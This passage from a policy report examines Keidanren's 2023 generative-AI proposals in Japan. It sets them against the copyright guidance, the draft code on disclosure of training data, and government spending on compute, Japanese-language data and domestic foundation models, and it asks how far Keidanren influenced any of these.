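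The table compares Keidanren's October requests with the guidance and its drafts.

| Keidanren's request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Clearer scope and more examples for Article 30-4 | Largely yes, including on mixed purposes, databases and pirated copies |
| No excessive burden if Japan adds an opt-out | No general opt-out, though blocking AI crawlers can matter |
| Clearer tests of similarity and dependence | Yes, with a presumption of dependence that worried industry |
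| No infringement risk for users | No |
| No concentration of risk on providers | Largely yes, since liability depends on each party's conduct |
| A system for returning profits | No compulsory scheme |

The draft's point about crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, was contentious. A developer might need permission if it evaded a website's block on AI crawlers and there were signs that the owner planned to sell the data for analysis. This would give website owners a limited opt-out, which the law itself does not contain. JANE welcomed the proposal and said most developers already respected such blocks. JEITA replied that websites also block crawlers to reduce the load on their servers, so a block alone is little evidence that the owner plans to sell data.

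The subcommittee did not go as far on pirated copies as the record industry wanted. A developer who knowingly trains on them is more likely to be liable for infringing outputs, but the training itself does not automatically fall outside Article 30-4.

Keidanren's request on profits was the least successful. The draft rejected a scheme that would let developers use works without permission but require them to pay compensation, on the ground that training does not normally harm the interests that copyright protects. The Recording Industry Association also opposed such a scheme, but did so because it wanted owners to control the use of their work. The remaining option was voluntary licences, which some newspaper publishers were already selling.

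No document shows that Keidanren brought about any of these results. SOFTIC (2024), a Japanese centre for software information, noted that the council had been discussing AI and copyright since June 2023, four months before the October proposal. The guidance cannot give companies complete certainty, because it does not bind the courts. A comment hosted by Meiji University (2024) had urged the subcommittee to stress that its reading was not official, since judges should interpret Article 30-4 in actual disputes. Eleven days after the guidance was published, JEITA wrote in *「知的財産推進計画2024」の策定に向けた意見* (2024) that it valued the attempt, but complained that the subcommittee had not involved the affected parties enough.

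### From guidance to a code

In its interim report of May 2024, the study group recommended combining law, technology and contracts, with creators paid through contracts. By October 2024 Keidanren had moved closer to the creators' side. It supported licences between creators and AI developers, as well as government help for individual creators in legal disputes. It was also willing to consider changing the Copyright Act if AI seriously threatened creative work.

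The government has since drafted a soft-law code of principles on generative AI, covering intellectual property protection and transparency. It would give rights holders a way to ask developers about training data. In an unsigned opinion on the draft, the writer supported trying the code before legal penalties and wanted foreign companies to follow it too. The writer saw a weakness in questions based on web addresses, because a developer could truthfully deny copying a film clip from the address an owner supplied even if it had copied the same clip from another site. The writer therefore asked that developers check for the work itself.

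The rice-cracker maker might not welcome more disclosure. If the illustrator learns that the picture book was in the training data, it becomes much easier to invoke the presumption of dependence against the company, which is selling the packets.

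## Why did Keidanren press for Japanese computing power, data and models?

Keidanren did not want Japanese companies to depend too heavily on foreign AI. It asked the government to help Japan build its own foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular uses) and to secure the chips, computers and data needed to train them. The government has since spent heavily on all of these. But officials and ruling-party politicians were already moving toward these policies before Keidanren published its first paper on generative AI, so the spending is better evidence that the government agreed with Keidanren than that Keidanren influenced it.

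### The reasons

Language was the first reason Keidanren's taskforce gave. In June 2023 Keidanren wrote that developers had trained most generative AI models on English data, which made it hard to get the best out of them in Japan. For example, an insurer that wants AI to answer complaints needs replies with the right level of politeness for each customer. A model trained on little Japanese business correspondence may get this wrong.

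The taskforce gave only half a sentence to economic security, the protection of supplies and technology that a country can't do without. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) later made the argument more fully. According to METI's *Approval of Plans for Ensuring a Stable Supply of Cloud Programs* (2024), companies based in Japan held about 30% of the domestic market for basic cloud services, which rent out computing over the internet. METI warned that any constraint on the supply of generative AI could have an enormous impact on the country.

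In October Keidanren added competition as a reason. If most Japanese companies built their services on one foreign model, its owner could raise prices or change the terms, and the companies would have few alternatives. The taskforce's other reason was that it hoped for more influence over international rules.

Keidanren wrote that Japan "lags significantly far behind" in foundation models for generative AI but had an advantage in several other fields, though its only example was image recognition and it gave no figures. It therefore wanted Japan to divide its "limited resources" among generative AI, basic research across AI as a whole, and the surrounding technology.

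### Chips, supercomputers and clouds

Keidanren's most urgent request was for help in buying graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that can do the vast number of simultaneous calculations needed to train an AI model. It described a "scramble" for them among countries and companies. A start-up can hardly outbid a large American cloud company, but a subsidy can help a Japanese provider buy thousands of GPUs and rent them out. Keidanren also wanted the government to step in if suppliers favoured other customers, but did not say how.

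Keidanren also asked for public money for supercomputers and research. Japan's largest supercomputer for AI was ABCI, at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). METI's slides *生成AI開発力強化に向けた取組について* (2024) gave its capacity as 0.8 exaflops, or 0.8 billion billion calculations per second, shared among about 3,000 users. The most advanced foundation models seemed to have used more than ten times as much computing power. The government set aside ¥40 billion to expand ABCI to 4.25 exaflops. According to the education and science ministry (MEXT, 2024), language model developers could reserve part of ABCI for up to 60 days, while researchers used the Fugaku supercomputer to work on more efficient training.

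Keidanren wanted a stable supply of key goods for AI and asked the government to consider domestic production. Domestic production would protect Japan if another country blocked exports, but it takes years to establish. METI has supported Preferred Networks, a Japanese company designing an energy-efficient AI chip, and the government has set up financial support for mass production of next-generation semiconductors. The large projects still depend on the American company Nvidia.

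Keidanren was more cautious on cloud services, asking only that Japan "explore the best means" of using domestic providers alongside foreign ones. Domestic providers can keep sensitive data under Japanese control and fees inside the country. Fees paid to foreign providers contribute to Japan's deficit in digital services, which METI put at ¥5.4 trillion in 2023.

The government's record on domestic clouds is mixed. In February 2024 METI launched the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC), which subsidises the computing that companies need to develop foundation models. METI's *GENIAC to be Launched as a Project for Enhancing Japan's Capability* (2024) described the aim as a domestic ability to develop generative AI. In the first cycle, developers trained their models on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. This was probably the quickest way to get GPUs, but it sent public money to the foreign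 providers that Japan wanted to rely on less. In later cycles METI let companies use any provider.

The government has also opened its own systems to a Japanese supplier. Jiji Press' *Sakura Internet Formally Selected as "Govt Cloud" Provider* reports that in March 2026 Sakura became the first domestic provider of the government cloud, alongside four American companies. Keidanren's proposal can't have prompted the call for applications, because the call closed five days before Keidanren published it. The call ran from 12 September to 12 October 2023, according to the Digital Agency's *Results of Public Offering for Government Cloud*.

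Neither of Keidanren's 2023 papers mentions electricity, although the AI Strategy Council's *Tentative Summary of AI Issues* had already noted that finding enough of it for the computers was a problem. Electricity supply has since become a serious constraint. *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて*, a 2025 set of slides from METI, says that connecting a large user to the grid can take more than ten years.

### Japanese text and pooled data

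Keidanren wanted government and business to build a large, high-quality Japanese-language database. It would combine material from national research agencies and other public bodies with data from companies. Developers could then train models on more than the Japanese text they found on the web, and the models might learn expressions particular to the language and culture. Keidanren knew that companies would hesitate to provide data, so it also asked for a framework to lower the risks and costs of doing so.

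Keidanren had a broader plan for pooling other kinds of data. It wanted companies and public bodies to start quickly with non-personal data, such as machine readings, in areas where they had reason to cooperate. For personal data, it recommended secure computing, which allows analysis without exposing the records. Several hospitals, for example, could study their patients together without sharing patient records.

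By late 2025, METI was supporting six data projects under GENIAC. They covered call-centre conversations, camera footage from shops and building sites, robot movements, medical images, 3D data on cities and buildings, and drawings of characters and backgrounds. METI's *Selection of Nine R&D Themes* (2026) then added nine projects to prepare manufacturing and other data for AI. These projects follow Keidanren's approach to pooling data, but each serves a particular field. Keidanren had also wanted a general Japanese-language database.

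Sharing data remains difficult. The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) found that factory data was still scattered among companies, and that worries about privacy law and trade secrets held back its use. A manufacturer may have good reason to keep its data private, because its machine settings can be what a competitor lacks. Keidanren did not explain how companies should decide which data to share and which to keep from competitors.

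### The AI Keidanren wanted built

Keidanren had called for "trusted quality AI" since 2019. In October 2023 it specified that such AI should not violate intellectual property rights, that appropriate profits should go back to data providers, and that developers should be able to delete specific data after training.

Deletion would be the hardest part. The surest method is to retrain the model without the unwanted data, at the cost that JEITA later stressed. Developers can also try to adjust the finished model to behave as if it had never been trained on the data, but it is hard to prove that nothing remains. If deletion worked, companies would be more willing to share data because they could withdraw it later. Keidanren presented deletion as a development goal and did not ask for a legal duty.

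Keidanren also wanted "AI with earning potential", meaning foundation models for images and video trained on Japanese content. It expected these to sell well abroad because pictures depend less on language than text does. A Japanese-language model, by contrast, is valuable at home because foreign developers pay less attention to Japanese. For text models that could be exported, Keidanren suggested using data from the countries where Japanese companies do business. METI took up a similar idea in 2024, proposing that Japanese developers work with local partners in Southeast Asia on models for languages such as Thai and Indonesian.

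METI shares the ambition for content. Its *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026) includes content production, manufacturing control and chemical development among the fields in which specialised Japanese models should win a large place in the world market. This is still an aim, and no sales figures yet show that Keidanren was right about the profits.

### Dominant developers and platforms

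Keidanren worried about the market power of both the companies that make models and the platforms through which customers use AI. A cloud company that owns a popular model could, for example, make a rival model more expensive to run on its service. If one company or a small group came to dominate, Keidanren wanted the government to prevent it from abusing its "superior bargaining position", a term from Japanese competition law for the power a business has over partners that can't easily go elsewhere. Keidanren also wanted Japan to have a say on how transparent foreign AI and platforms should be and what technical standards they should follow.

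Keidanren hoped that Japanese models would give customers another option. It did not name any company or propose a new competition law. Japan has since acted against dominance in related markets. According to Digital Watch's *Japan's draft Integrated Innovation Strategy 2023*, the Fair Trade Commission designated Apple, its iTunes subsidiary and Google under a new law covering areas such as app stores and search engines. That may help companies that distribute AI through phones, but it does not determine who controls the models.

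### How much the government spent, and when it decided

Keidanren's October proposal does not specify a sum of money or a number of GPUs, so nobody can say whether the government met the request in full. METI aimed for 60 exaflops of new computing capacity by the end of fiscal 2027 and reported about 9.8 by March 2025.

The main commitments are below. They overlap in places, so the amounts should not be added together.

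| Date | What the money was for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 extra budget | Subsidies for private computing | ¥116.6 billion |
| Fiscal 2023 extra budget | Expansion of ABCI | ¥40 billion |
| Fiscal 2023 extra budget | Faster development of AI, including help with computing | ¥29 billion |
| February–August 2024 | First cycle of GENIAC | About ¥9.5 billion |
| April 2024 | GPU clouds from five groups, including Sakura and KDDI | Up to ¥72.5 billion |
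| By September 2024 | Computing capacity at SoftBank | Up to ¥42.1 billion |
| By fiscal 2030 | Public support for AI and semiconductors | ¥10 trillion or more |
| Fiscal 2026 | Domestic foundation model for robots and other machines | ¥387.3 billion |

GENIAC supported 53 projects in its first three cycles, and METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026) announced a fourth.

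The government's policy predated Keidanren's October 2023 proposal, although the spending followed it. METI's policy on securing the supply of cloud programs dates from 19 January 2023. The ruling party's first AI white paper appeared in April, and in May the AI Strategy Council called computing resources and data the most important things for the government to develop. In July, Kishida's AI adviser Hideki Murai told Reuters (2023) that computing power was the government's "key priority".

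METI opened GENIAC's first call for applications on 10 November, 24 days after Keidanren published the proposal. Officials are unlikely to have designed and financed the programme in that time. Keidanren may have strengthened the case for spending by showing that big business supported it, but no known document credits Keidanren with any of these programmes. The Liberal Democratic Party counts the large-scale computing support among the results of its own white papers.

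The spending also differs from the balance Keidanren wanted. Almost all the money in the table is for computing, chips and generative AI, and little is clearly for basic research. However, ABCI also serves research on image recognition and drug discovery, and the table leaves out ordinary science budgets.

### Are national models a waste of money?

Critics can argue that a Japanese general-purpose model will always be behind American ones because American developers have more money and computing power. By the time Japan catches up with one of their models, they will have released a better one. Japanese companies would then have to choose between an inferior domestic product and a foreign one that was already available.

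The best available result for a Japanese model partly supports Keidanren's view that a Japanese developer can do well in its own language. METI reported in November 2025 that a GENIAC developer had trained a model with 100 billion parameters (adjustable values) from scratch and had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese. That is impressive for a programme of GENIAC's size, but GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was no longer OpenAI's best model when METI reported the result. METI's slides also omit the scores and the name of the test.

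The government still thinks Japan has to catch up. In June 2026 METI announced ¥387.3 billion in aid for a domestic model led by Noetra, a company founded by SoftBank and other firms. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* describes the aim as helping the country catch up with the United States and China in AI that controls robots. Chen (2026) reported in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* that the aid could total ¥1 trillion over five years, with later payments depending on progress. The government could therefore stop funding the model if it falls too far behind.

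A domestic model can be useful even if it isn't the best. If a foreign supplier cut off access, a model a year or two behind would be much better than none. Developers could also adapt it for factories or hospitals. NEDO, the agency that funds the work, says in its project summary *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業* that the trained model's weights (the values it learned) will be released within Japan. Companies could then build on the model without a foreign owner's consent.

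Japan's ruling party has moved towards this more limited case. In its 2026 white paper, it said that having a domestic general-purpose model was "strategically insufficient" in itself, and it rejected complete self-sufficiency. Akihisa Shiozaki, one of the party's main AI policymakers, said Japan was not trying to compete directly with American foundation models, according to MLex's *Japan not seeking domestic AI replacement of US foundation models*. Keidanren was already close to this position in 2023, when it warned against relying "overly" on foreign models and wanted to keep investing in other kinds of AI.

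Noetra's planned reliance on American chips weakens the security argument, though. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia GPUs, with operations due to begin in June 2028. A Japanese model trained on these chips protects its users if a foreign AI company withdraws its service. It helps much less if the United States restricts chip exports, although a finished model would keep running on the machines already in Japan.

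Much also depends on whether companies use what the government pays for. The Cabinet Office (2026) called Japan's slow adoption of AI a major bottleneck for developing it, since developers learn from how people use their models. Noetra has an advantage because many of the 44 companies and organisations that have invested in it are manufacturers that could use its models. The participants include Hitachi, NEC and Nippon Steel, which each had an executive serving as a Keidanren vice-chair in 2023.
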